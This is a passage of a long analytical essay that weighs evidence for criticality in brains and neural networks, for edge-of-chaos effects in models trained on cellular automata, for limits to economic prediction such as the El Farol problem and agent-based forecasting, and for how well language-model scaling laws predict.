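A system at a critical point has no typical scale, but a system can lack a typical scale for other reasons. Suppose a burst doubles in size at every step and has a fixed chance of stopping each time. If that chance is about 29 per cent, the probability of reaching at least size s is about 1/√s, the same scaling as for large bursts at a branching ratio of 1. Any other chance of stopping also produces a power law, with a different exponent, so the process doesn't have to be tuned to a critical value.

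Many researchers therefore also check whether the exponents for size and duration satisfy the formula for γ. Sipling and colleagues point out that this tests only for the absence of a typical scale, and that several systems without a critical point pass it. A random walk that steps up or down on the toss of a fair coin also passes, if each stretch between leaving zero and returning to it is treated as an avalanche. The avalanche's duration has an exponent of 3/2 and its size, the area under the path, has an exponent of 4/3, so the formula correctly gives a γ of 1.5. A single walker has no interacting parts, so passing the test can't show that many neurons are at a collective critical point.

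The exponents also depend on how researchers process the recordings. *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* reports recordings from electrodes inside human brains. As the researchers widened the time bins more than a hundredfold, the size exponent fell from about 3.1 to about 1.3, because wider bins join separate events into larger avalanches. An exponent of 3/2 in such data is therefore partly a result of the chosen bin width. Avalanche sizes still followed a power law at every bin width the researchers used, which they took as a sign that the brain is close to a critical state.

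Another problem is sparse sampling, because electrodes record only a small part of the tissue. If each neuron in a chain of 1,000 activates the next, the true branching ratio is 1. But if the electrodes detect one neuron in ten at random, on average only a tenth of the detected neurons' successors are detected, so the measured ratio is about 0.1. The chain then appears as about 90 separate bursts, nine tenths of which involve a single neuron. An electrode that pools the signals of many neurons can cause the opposite error by merging unrelated bursts into one.

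Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011), in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, answered critics who doubted that the data followed a power law. They found that a power law fitted significantly better than exponential, lognormal and gamma distributions, with or without a cut-off at large sizes. This is good evidence that the distribution is a power law, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the doubling bursts and the random walk also produce power laws.

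### Slow resources as a rival explanation

Sipling and colleagues propose a different cause. Firing uses up energy and chemical supplies that recover much more slowly than a neuron fires, so their levels at any moment depend on recent activity. The researchers call this dependence memory, though it doesn't involve remembering facts. They argue that it can link the activity of distant neurons over a wide range of conditions, even if the brain does not stay near a boundary.

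Their main evidence is a 2025 model by Di Ventra's group of activity and resources on a square grid. Avalanches in the model fitted power laws when the resource decay time was anywhere from about 25 to 82 units. Below that range there was very little activity, and above it activity never stopped. The researchers think it is simpler to treat the whole range as one phase than to suppose that all of it lies close to a critical point that nobody has found.

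A broad critical phase is a reasonable alternative to a single critical point, but it hasn't displaced that older explanation. A system on a finite grid can look critical for some distance on either side of a critical point, because the grid is too small to show that correlations eventually fade. The case for a separate phase would be stronger if the range that looks critical stayed as wide on much larger grids. The researchers also recognise that their evidence comes from models, and they propose slowing energy production in cultured neurons with a drug and watching the avalanches. The power laws should quickly disappear if the tissue is at a critical point, but persist if it is in a broad phase.

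### Replies from the defenders

John Beggs answered an earlier set of counterexamples in 2022. According to Sipling and colleagues, he argued that signs of criticality in a real neural system must come from collective behaviour, involve correlations over long times and support information processing. These requirements exclude the random walk, but Sipling and colleagues say the slow-resource model meets all three. Their only evidence that it meets the third comes from a method for solving hard computational problems, not from brains.

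Defenders can also point to experiments that push tissue away from its normal state. In 2005, Clayton Haldeman and Beggs used chemicals to encourage or suppress firing in cortical tissue, and avalanche sizes departed from a power law in both cases. In a 2019 experiment, covering one of an animal's eyes disrupted the power laws in its visual cortex, but they returned after about a day. The return suggests that something regulates the tissue, but it doesn't show that the target is a critical point, because slow resources would also need time to recover. The chemical experiment shows that conditions differ on either side of normal activity, but not how narrow the region between them is.

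Another reply, called quasi-criticality, is that a brain receives too much input to be exactly critical but stays near the critical point. On this view, its exponents change with the input but still satisfy the formula for γ. This accounts for the varying exponents, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, particularly because systems without a critical point can satisfy the same formula.

Mischke, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating neural network criticality and resource dynamics with Rydberg gases*, show what stronger evidence could look like. They used very cold atoms in place of neurons. An excited atom can excite others at a certain distance under laser light. The researchers changed the density of the gas to move it from near silence to sustained activity, and the transition occurred close to where they had calculated a branching ratio of 1. Near that point, the exponents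 were 1.72 for size and 2.31 for duration. These predict a γ of 1.82, and the researchers measured 1.77.

The gas also loses atoms slowly and the researchers replenish them, much as a brain restores its resources. Slowly changing resources and a true transition can therefore exist in the same system, and finding one in a brain wouldn't rule out the other. The experiment doesn't show where real brains operate. That would require a similar map of how brain tissue's activity changes with its settings, and Mischke and colleagues note that biologists lack the fine control and complete recordings needed to make one.

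### Avalanches in untrained networks

Ghavasieh and colleagues applied the same analysis to artificial networks. They sent random inputs through untrained tanh networks with 3,000 layers and collected about four million avalanches. An avalanche's duration was the number of layers for which the signal stayed stronger than at the start, and its size was the total excess over those layers. Both quantities followed power laws when the starting weights were close to the critical setting. The exponents, extrapolated to very wide layers, were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. In the widest networks, with 1,000 units per layer, γ was about 1.53, while the formula gave 1.59.

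The researchers compare these values with the crackling of a magnet as its magnetisation changes, which has nearly the same exponents. The values are also very close to those of the random walk, 4/3, 3/2 and 1.5, possibly because each layer in a network of finite width multiplies the signal by a slightly random factor. At the critical setting, the signal's strength therefore wanders up and down much like the walker. If so, the power laws confirm that the signal neither grows nor fades on average, but they add little evidence of a deeper similarity to brains. Their exponents also differ from those of the branching process, which are 3/2 for size and 2 for duration.

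In untrained ResNets, γ was about 2, as in the branching process, although the power laws were less clear. That analysis leaves out training, which also adjusts a ResNet's normalisation.

This work is well suited to testing whether criticality causes good performance because the researchers chose the starting weights and then observed whether each network learned. The height of the susceptibility peak correlated with the width of the trainable range, at 0.83 for handwritten digits and 0.58 for small photographs. These results are evidence that starting conditions affect learning, but they don't show that a network must be near a critical point once it has learned.

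### Eighty trained image classifiers

In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) used two measures of how far each of 80 published, trained models was from a critical point. The models sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes.

- The first is based on σ, defined here as the average activity of the output layer divided by that of the input layer. The distance from criticality is |1 − σ|.
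- The second is a Lyapunov exponent for the network. If Λ is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a tiny change in its input, and L is the number of layers, the exponent is ln(Λ)/L.

Both distances tended to fall over the decade as accuracy rose. The rank correlation with year of publication was 0.72 for accuracy, −0.37 for the first distance and −0.46 for the exponent. All the networks had positive exponents, and those with exponents closer to zero tended to be more accurate. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between families of networks, measures of size alone explained 7 to 20 per cent of the variation in accuracy, the two measures of criticality explained 32 to 50 per cent, and all the measures together explained just over 60 per cent.

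Depth is a confound because calculating the exponent involves dividing by the number of layers. If Λ is 100, the exponent is 0.46 for a network with 10 layers and 0.046 for one with 100. Deeper networks therefore appear closer to criticality even when Λ is the same. Vock and Meisel checked for this by using Λ itself, which also predicted accuracy.

A more serious problem is that both measures can change without changing a finished network's answers. The network gives each class a score and picks the highest. Dividing all the scores by ten makes σ and Λ ten times smaller, but the same class still has the highest score. We could therefore rescale the scores to set either σ to 1 or the exponent to zero without changing any answers. So being closer to criticality in this sense can't make a finished network more accurate, though it may reflect something about training that also improves accuracy.

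In a comparison of older and newer versions of the same networks, a newer training recipe raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points and brought most of the networks closer to criticality. Differences in architecture can't explain these changes, but the recipe may have affected accuracy and closeness to criticality separately.

### Training networks to stay critical

Vock and Meisel also intervened in training, which is a better test of cause. They added a penalty to the error that a network tries to reduce:

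penalty = α·(λₜ − λ)².

Here λ is the network's current exponent, λₜ is the target and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, networks trained on handwritten digits had positive exponents. With it, the exponents stayed close to zero and the networks were more accurate for all four kinds of starting weights. Targets of −0.2 and 0.2 gave lower accuracy than a target of zero. Since a target of −0.2 makes the networks even less sensitive, this suggests that reduced sensitivity alone does not explain the benefit. A very strong penalty also reduced accuracy, because it interfered with learning the task.

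Vock and Meisel then trained networks on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. Under standard training, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, and the exponent rose. An existing remedy, which resets inactive units, prevented both changes. The penalty worked equally well, and accuracy varied with the exponent along the same curve under both methods. Vock and Meisel conclude that the relationship is causal.

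The experiment shows that the penalty helps, but the benefit may come from another of its effects, such as keeping the weights small. Comparing this penalty with one that limits the weights by the same amount without fixing the exponent would help separate these explanations.

Their last test concerns model collapse, the loss of quality when models learn from the output of earlier models. They trained a network to generate handwritten digits, trained a second on its output, and continued for 40 generations. Under standard training, by around generation 25 a classifier trained on the generated images did no better than guessing, at 10 per cent accuracy. With the penalty, a classifier trained on the images still reached 94.7 per cent after 40 generations.

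This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that loss of criticality causes the collapse. At generation 25, the exponent suddenly turned negative and the generator began to produce almost the same image every time. These may be the same event, because a generator whose output hardly depends on its input necessarily has a very negative exponent. Before that, from about generation 15, the exponent had been close to zero while the images were already getting worse, so being near the critical point did not preserve their quality.

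### When criticality and accuracy conflict

In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) replaced the penalty from their earlier paper with a rule that each unit follows without information about the whole network. A unit that responds too little to changes in the input strengthens some of its incoming connections, and one that responds too much weakens them. The rule brought networks with nine hidden layers to a σ of 1 and an exponent near zero, with starting weights that ranged from far too weak to far too strong.

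The result for σ is nearly built into the rule, because the threshold for responding too much is the average variation of the input. If every layer varies as much as the input, the ratio of output to input is 1. The exponent is a more independent check because the rule doesn't use it.

The network classified handwritten digits most accurately after ordinary training alone, which moved it away from the critical point. The more strongly the researchers applied the rule alongside this training, the closer the network stayed to the critical point and the less accurately it classified the digits.

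Criticality is therefore not enough for good performance, and a network can do better by moving away from it. But the result doesn't show that criticality itself does harm. The rule doesn't use information about the task, and its changes to the weights tended to point slightly against those of ordinary training, so it may have damaged what the network had learned, whatever the exponent's final value. Vock and Meisel suggest guiding the rule with information about the task, as the penalty in their earlier work did. But if a method helps only when combined with the task in the right way, distance from criticality can't be the only thing that determines performance.

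### Language models trained on cellular automata

The edge of chaos may also matter in a model's training data. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on Wolfram's elementary cellular automata, with one rule per copy. Each copy received windows of 100 cells over 60 time steps and learned to predict later rows.

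The researchers then froze the inner layers of each model and trained only new input and output layers for other tasks. In an easy puzzle, squares changed colour in a fixed order, and in a harder one, shapes also turned and moved. Other models had to predict the next move in games between strong chess players, or find the best move in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps.

The researchers measured the complexity of each rule's patterns mainly by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct pieces in a sequence and so is low for repetitive patterns. Most models eventually solved the puzzles almost perfectly, so the researchers compared how quickly the models learned. For Nim, they lowered the target to 20 per cent accuracy because most models couldn't do better.

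| Task | Measure of performance | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 |
| Hard puzzle | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 |
| Chess | Final accuracy | 0.44 |
| Nim | Speed in reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that complexity accounts for only about 15 per cent of the differences in speed on the hard puzzle. More importantly, it indicates a steady rise with complexity rather than a peak at the edge of chaos. Models trained on chaotic rules (class 3) also did better on average than those trained on simple ones. Zhang and colleagues base their claim of a peak on the good chess results for class 4 and on a few chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, that did badly on chess and the hard puzzle, which they say may be because such rules are too random to predict.

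That explanation doesn't fit the task well. Every elementary rule is deterministic, so the current row determines the next one as fully under a chaotic rule as under a simple one. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and rule 105 gives the opposite result. Knowing the value of any single cell doesn't help predict the result, which may make these rules hard to learn for a reason unrelated to chaos.

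The poor results for simple rules can also be explained by the training data. The windows came from runs of 1,000 steps, and a class 1 automaton reaches a steady state long before the end. Most of its windows are therefore uniform, and a model trained on them learns almost nothing. This means the results partly reflect how much there was to learn from each rule's data. Testing the edge-of-chaos claim would require comparing rules that are equally hard to learn but lie at different distances from the boundary.

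Zhang and colleagues examined what the models had learned and found that those trained on complex rules paid more attention to earlier rows, although the latest row is enough to apply the rule. The correlation between complexity and this attention was 0.66. They conjecture that the models had found a more elaborate solution that carried over to other tasks, but they didn't test this by stopping a model from using the earlier rows. When they shuffled the order of the rows in the training data, models trained on the shuffled data learned the easy puzzle more slowly. This shows that the models benefited from the way the patterns change over time as well as from the patterns in each row.

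The paper also cites Mitchell and colleagues' 1993 experiment as evidence that rules near the edge of chaos are better at complex tasks, even though the experiment failed to reproduce Packard's result and its best rules were not near the edge.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) tested automaton data in more realistic conditions but didn't repeat the earlier experiment. The researchers trained language models first on patterns from automata whose rule is a small neural network, and then on ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was lower than in models trained only on text, by 8.6 per cent for a model with 400 million weights and 5.8 per cent for one with 3 billion. Preliminary training on automata also worked better than the same amount of preliminary training on text. These gains support Zhang and colleagues' broader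 idea that a model can learn something useful from patterns with no human meaning. They don't show that the best patterns lie at the edge of chaos, because comparing automata with text doesn't vary the distance from that edge.

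## Whether economies resist mathematical analysis

Economies are the other standard example of a complex adaptive system, and in one respect they should be harder to analyse than brains or trained networks. Economies are made up of people, who try to predict what others will do and act accordingly, so a forecast that everyone believes can turn out wrong because people act on it. Economists have published forecasts for decades, which leaves a long record to check.

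### Hayek's pattern predictions

The economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished between predicting particular events and predicting patterns. In *The theory of complex phenomena*, an essay he finished in 1961, he argued that people who study complex systems should mostly try to predict patterns. For example, an economist can predict that a cap on rents far below the market level will cause a shortage of flats, but not which families will fail to find one. A pattern prediction can be a statistical law or a guarantee, but not an exact prediction.

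Hayek thought that economists would always lack some of the information they needed. In his Nobel lecture, published on the Nobel Prize organisation's page *Friedrich von Hayek*, he said that people can measure only some aspects of complex events. His example was the theory that unemployment depends on total spending. He considered it false, even though he thought it was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong statistical support. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, distinguishes this lack of data from the limits of the theory itself. A model may be too incomplete to explain events fully, even with all the data.

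Pattern predictions rule out fewer outcomes than exact ones, so they are harder to refute. For example, a prediction of a shortage that gives neither its size nor its timing is compatible with many outcomes. The introduction to a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena* suggests addressing this by turning a prediction about a pattern into a precise claim, such as where the boundary between ordered and disordered behaviour lies.

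### The El Farol problem

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagines 100 people who decide separately each week whether to spend an evening at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 people go. They can't consult one another, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

No forecast they all share can be right. If everyone expects 40 people, all 100 go, and if everyone expects 80, nobody goes. A shared forecast always produces an attendance of 0 or 100, but forecasting either of those numbers also fails, because everyone goes when they expect an empty bar and nobody goes when they expect a full one.

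Arthur simulated people who each had several simple forecasting rules. Suppose the last five weekly attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. A rule that repeats last week's figure predicts 35, so people who trust it go to the bar. A rule that repeats the figure from five weeks ago predicts 76, so people who trust it stay at home. Everyone follows whichever of their rules has been most accurate so far, and updates the rules' records when the new figure comes in.

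Attendance kept changing from week to week, but its average always converged to 60. Arthur explains this by supposing that, for a long time, 70 per cent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people. Only about 30 people would then go, so rules that predicted about 30 would have the best records, and more people would start going. On average, 40 per cent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and the rest predicted fewer, although people kept switching rules.

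Once Arthur had assigned the rules and set the starting figures, nothing in the simulation depended on chance. Someone who knew every person's rules could have calculated each week's attendance, but nobody in the bar did. This is Hayek's data problem, and it doesn't affect the average. If each person went independently with a probability of 0.6, attendance would average 60 with a standard deviation of about 5. It would be between 50 and 70 in most weeks, and the average over a year would usually be within one or two people of 60.

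Arthur found the average by running the model, as Loosemore would have expected. Arthur thought the problem looked difficult to analyse and that his explanation would not be easy to make mathematically exact.

The average also depends on people having different rules. Arthur points out that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, everyone would always go. If everyone had the same set of rules, they would all trust the same one each week, so attendance would always be 0 or 100. This possibility also matters for populations of AI agents built on one model. Arthur expected his results to hold even if people could invent cleverer rules. But a later simulation of a simple market, in which agents evolved their rules by variation and selection, showed no tendency towards a long-run equilibrium.

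### Games that players may never learn

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised El Farol into the Minority Game in 1997, as Arthur recounts in *The El Farol Bar Problem*. Players in both games have only two options. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) studied games with many more options. They asked whether players who learn from experience settle on fixed strategies, as they would at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

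In their model, Alice and Bob each have 50 possible moves, and a computer draws the payoffs for every pair of moves at random. A setting called Γ relates the two players' payoffs. At −1, whatever Alice wins, Bob loses. At 0, their payoffs are unrelated. Each player keeps a score Q for every move, based on how well it does against the other's current mix of moves:

new Q = (1 − α)·old Q + latest payoff.

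The memory-loss setting α is 0 if players weight all past rounds equally and 1 if they remember only the latest. A player chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the move's score and β is how strongly the player favours high-scoring moves.

The ratio of α to β determines how strongly a player favors moves with higher payoffs. If a move keeps earning the same payoff, its score settles at that payoff divided by α. If one move earns one unit more than another, the player therefore chooses it e^(β/α) times as often. That is about 1.65 times as often when α/β is 2, and about 22,000 times as often when α/β is 0.1. Players with long memories strongly favor moves that earn slightly more, and the other player's response can then wipe out that advantage.

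Galla and Farmer found that play usually converged when one player's gain was close to the other's loss and memories were short, and usually failed to converge when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In some games the strategies cycled, and in others they were chaotic. In the most complicated case, a move could be very likely for a while and then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Payoffs changed in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as prices do in financial markets.

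Galla and Farmer also calculated the boundary between the stable and unstable regions with a method from statistical physics, which averages over all the random payoff tables in the limit of infinitely many moves. The calculated boundary agreed well with their simulations. Nobody could forecast the moves in a chaotic game for long, but analysis could predict which settings would make games chaotic. Hayek's critics could test this kind of precise pattern prediction. The most complicated behaviour appeared at a Γ of about −0.6, though Galla and Farmer didn't know why.

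*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the model and finds that complex behaviour becomes more likely as players are added. Simulation also becomes much harder, because with ten players and ten moves each, every player's payoff table has ten billion entries. In the two-player study, analysis had mainly made the simulations more rigorous, but the 2016 paper describes it as essential for understanding large games, which were too large to run. Loosemore expected the opposite problem, in which researchers could run a system but not analyse it.

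Real markets don't have random payoffs, however, and real people may learn differently. The model's players score the moves they didn't make as fully as those they did, which means setting one parameter to 1. In experiments with people, that parameter had ranged from 0 to 0.94. Galla and Farmer say that real decisions may well fall near or inside the chaotic region, but most of the experiments used games with few moves. Their model offers a possible cause of market turbulence but doesn't show that it is the actual one.

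### The equilibrium economist's reply

An economist who relies on equilibrium can claim El Farol as a success, because theory gives the average attendance without a simulation. Arthur notes that if the problem is treated as a game of prediction, predicting more than 60 people with a probability of 0.4, and fewer with a probability of 0.6, is a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't explain how people with crude rules reach that average, which is what Arthur wanted to know, but a forecaster may not need the explanation.

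The same economist can object that people wouldn't go on playing badly forever. If Bob's moves follow a cycle, Alice can learn it and profit. Galla and Farmer accept this for cycles and for simple kinds of chaos. They conjecture that, whatever the learning method, the chaos in some games is too complicated for any player to collect enough data to exploit it, but they tested only one method.

Another objection is that a modeller who gives up perfect rationality has to choose among endless rules of behaviour, because there is only one way to be perfectly rational and any number of ways to fall short of it. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, trace this complaint about a "wilderness of bounded rationality" to a 1980 paper by Christopher Sims. Critics say that models of this kind have so many settings that a modeller can make them match any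 pattern in past data. The objection is serious for a model that only reproduces the past, but much weaker for one that forecasts data its builders haven't used.

### Velupillai's argument from computability

The economist Kumaraswamy Velupillai supported complexity economics, but in *Economics and the Complexity Vision* (2003) he complained that two collections of essays promoting it still relied on classical mathematical analysis. He called the methods of classical analysis "devoid of numerical content" and objected that the essays ignored recursion theory, the study of what algorithms can compute.

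The complaint concerns the difference between proving that something exists and having a way to find it. In a market for one good, buyers want more than sellers offer if the price is very low, and less if it is very high. If demand and supply change smoothly, some price in between must balance them. Anyone can find that price by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the range and keeping the half that must contain it. Ten tests narrow the range about a thousandfold. In an economy with thousands of goods, this search no longer works because each price affects demand for other goods. Economists can still prove under standard assumptions that balancing prices exist, but the proof alone doesn't show that a computer or a market could find them.

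Limits on computation are a good reason not to treat a proof of equilibrium as a forecast. But like undecidability in cellular automata, they mostly affect methods that must give exact answers in every case. A forecaster needs an approximate answer for one economy and can check it against what happens.

### The forecasting record

Economic forecasters usually try to predict the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) cites figures showing that the International Monetary Fund's year-ahead forecasts for advanced economies are wrong by about 1.3 percentage points on average. If an economy normally grows by about 2 per cent a year, an error of that size can hide the difference between a good year and a poor one.

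Economists mainly use two standard kinds of model. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several quantities, such as growth and inflation, from their own recent values. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model derives them from assumptions about how households and firms plan ahead and how markets balance. *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, by Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoglu and Rossi, found no single best forecasting method. For output growth, simple extrapolation from past growth was typically most accurate over short periods and the DSGE model over long ones, while for inflation the results were reversed.

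An agent-based model instead simulates people and firms one by one. Poledna and colleagues built one of Austria with a simulated counterpart for every person and firm, almost nine million people in all. These agents follow simple rules and forecast growth and inflation by extrapolation. The researchers started the model from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each and averaged the results. They concluded that it could compete with VAR and DSGE models up to three years ahead. Poledna, Miess and Hommes's *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, had claimed that the model could "significantly outperform" them in the long run.

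Some of this accuracy may not come from the simulated people. The model uses fitted statistical equations for exports, imports, government spending and growth in the euro area, and Austria's exports are worth about half the value its economy adds. The test period also began after the 2008 financial crisis and ended before the pandemic.

Later models suggest that the approach is improving. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) reports significantly smaller errors across several countries than either simple extrapolation or the model by Poledna and colleagues. Jaraiz built a much smaller model, with about 2,000 simulated workers, and took almost all his data from one table of what each industry buys from the others. In his model, firms start when demand is unmet and close when they run out of money. His paper gives these average errors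 for forecasts of GDP growth a year ahead, except the fourth, which follows from the two above it.

| Forecast | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| WIFO, an Austrian research institute | 0.48 |
| Jaraiz's model, Austria, all nine years from 2011 to 2019 | 1.22 |
| The same, five years without a crisis | 0.42 |
| The same, the other four years | About 2.2 |
| Jaraiz's model, Sweden, normal years | 0.80 |

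The figure of 0.42 is less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster doesn't know in advance which years will be normal. The model also overestimated growth by an average of 3.7 points in Germany and 2.76 in France, which makes it useless there in its present form. Jaraiz acknowledges these failures and blames them partly on the countries' dependence on exports, which a model of one country at a time handles badly.

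Economists are also still developing equilibrium models. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, trained partly on data simulated with a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. In forecasts for late 2017 to mid-2025, the transformer did at least as well as a vector autoregression (VAR), a standard statistical model, on everything except wage growth and hours worked, where the VAR was slightly better.

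Agent-based models, which simulate the parts of an economy, have so far forecast about as well as vector autoregressions, which don't represent those parts, or somewhat better. They should forecast much better if simulating the parts were the only way to find how an economy behaves. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models don't consistently beat simple extrapolation, as they should if equilibrium theory captured everything important. Several quite different methods therefore give economists useful but inaccurate statistical laws for the economy as a whole.

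### How far economies resemble minds

Hayek extended his theory of complex phenomena from markets to the human mind in *The Sensory Order*. Wible (2025), reviewing a book that applies Hayek's ideas to institutions, warns that science and government work quite differently from markets, although economists have long drawn analogies between them. Comparisons between economies and minds need similar care.

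In both economies and minds, no unit has information about the whole, and averages may be predictable even when particular events aren't. But the El Farol problem depends on people acting on forecasts of what the others will do. The weights in a neural network don't forecast anything, so publishing a prediction about the network doesn't change them.

Hayek's data problem is also much smaller for an artificial network. Economists can't observe what millions of people know and intend, while engineers can read every weight in their network and record the activity of every unit. The engineers still face the theory problem, since having all the weights and activities doesn't explain what they do together.

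The largest difference between an economy and a neural network is that an economy has no designer who sets its objective and can run it again. Governments, households and firms each pursue their own aims, and nobody can rerun 2008 with different interest rates. Engineers choose the error that a network's training reduces, and can retrain the network from the same starting weights with one change and compare the results.

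Researchers can put themselves in the engineers' position by simulating an economy. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster, open-source version of the model by Poledna and colleagues, which the Bank of Canada has adapted for policy analysis. In one demonstration, a computer calculated how a small change in each of 17 settings, including tax rates and household behaviour, would affect the simulated economy's growth, and adjusted the settings to increase it. Programs train neural networks in much the same way.

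When the aim was growth over four quarters, estimating these effects by comparing runs with slightly different settings raised growth to only 40 to 73 per cent. Firms in the model hire whole workers, so a tiny change can lead a firm to hire one more person, and such jumps accumulate. Tracing the effects through a single run raised growth to about 150 per cent, even in runs with random events that the search hadn't used. No real economy could grow that fast, and the researchers offer the exercise only as a test of the software. But as in the training of neural networks, a guided search improved the chosen outcome without anyone deriving the system's behaviour from its rules.

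Economists' difficulty in steering real economies is therefore weak evidence that engineers can't shape a machine's behaviour. Engineers have the greatest advantage over economists during training and testing. Once people are using the machine, engineers can still restart the program, but they can't undo what it has already done.

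## How much of the behaviour of large trained models was predicted

Engineers can forecast how a network will behave, train it and compare the result with the forecast. Developers of large language models have a strong reason to do this, because their biggest training runs cost too much to repeat. They have been much better at predicting a model's average error than its specific abilities.

### Average error

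A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2.53, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.53), or about 8 per cent.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's average error to its size, data or computing budget. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, and it takes its name from their model Chinchilla:

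L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for limited model size and the third is for limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted the five constants to the results, rather than deriving them from the rules for the units.

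Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered most of the data from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which give these predictions:

| Weights | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
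| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

The computing needed is roughly proportional to N times D, so each row takes 100 times as much computing as the one above. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that their constants fit the data better than the original ones. The original constants also implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla and their two other methods also pointed to 20. Hoffmann and colleagues' software had stopped before it reached the best fit. For the model in the first row, the original constants give a loss of 2.531, almost the same as the new ones. For the model in the last row, they give 1.897 instead of 1.955. The gap is only 3 per cent, but under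 the corrected law a developer would need about 20 times as much computing to close it.

### A partial derivation

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives how fast the loss should fall with more data. The argument starts from the fact that knowing a word helps predict nearby words more than distant ones.

1. The correlation between two tokens that are n places apart falls roughly as n^(−b).
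2. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect real ones only up to the distance at which n^(−b) equals P^(−1/2), which is n = P^(1/(2b)).
3. A longer stretch of preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The improvement still to be had after n tokens falls as n^(−g).
4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives an avoidable loss that falls as P^(−g/(2b)).

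For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI models, g is 0.325 and b is 0.88, so the exponent is about 0.185. Ten times as much data should cut the avoidable loss by about 35 per cent. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. Both exponents agreed, within the margins of error, with the losses of networks that Cagnetta and colleagues trained.

This is an advance on fitting, but it predicts only one of the five constants, an exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to estimate g from the losses of trained networks, because counting every possible stretch of text is infeasible, so the prediction doesn't come from the text alone. Their tests reached back only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can use more than 100,000. The derivation also hardly involves the network's units. They assumed that the network quickly learns to use whatever correlations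 the data reveal, and derived the exponent from the language.

### How far the laws extrapolate

The clearest success is Delphi, a set of language models that the Marin team built to a single recipe. The largest has 25 billion weights and was trained on about 630 billion tokens. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team registered a forecast of this model's final loss before training it. The forecast used only models with at most one three-hundredth of the largest model's computing budget, and came within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss.

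*Meta Models* (2026) reports that the team's forecast was wrong by 0.018 on average across all seven of Delphi's larger runs, including repeats with different random starts. A plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs was wrong by 0.149, about eight times as much. The models behaved regularly, but forecasting them accurately still required the right method of extrapolation.

Similar laws hold outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a law fitted to small training runs on particle physics data predicted the losses of five later models, with up to 113 times as much computing, to within 0.7 per cent. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) uses the older Chinchilla data. There, a law fitted to models of up to 4 billion weights predicts the 24 larger ones with average errors of 0.8 to 1.3 per cent. This test is weaker because the results were already public when the researchers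 chose their formulas.

Stating errors as percentages of the loss makes these forecasts look more precise than they are. At the scale of the last row in the table, a 1 per cent error in the loss corresponds to a factor of about 2.4 in computing. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the usual fitting procedure to four published sets of models, including Delphi, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training budget. The curves' estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

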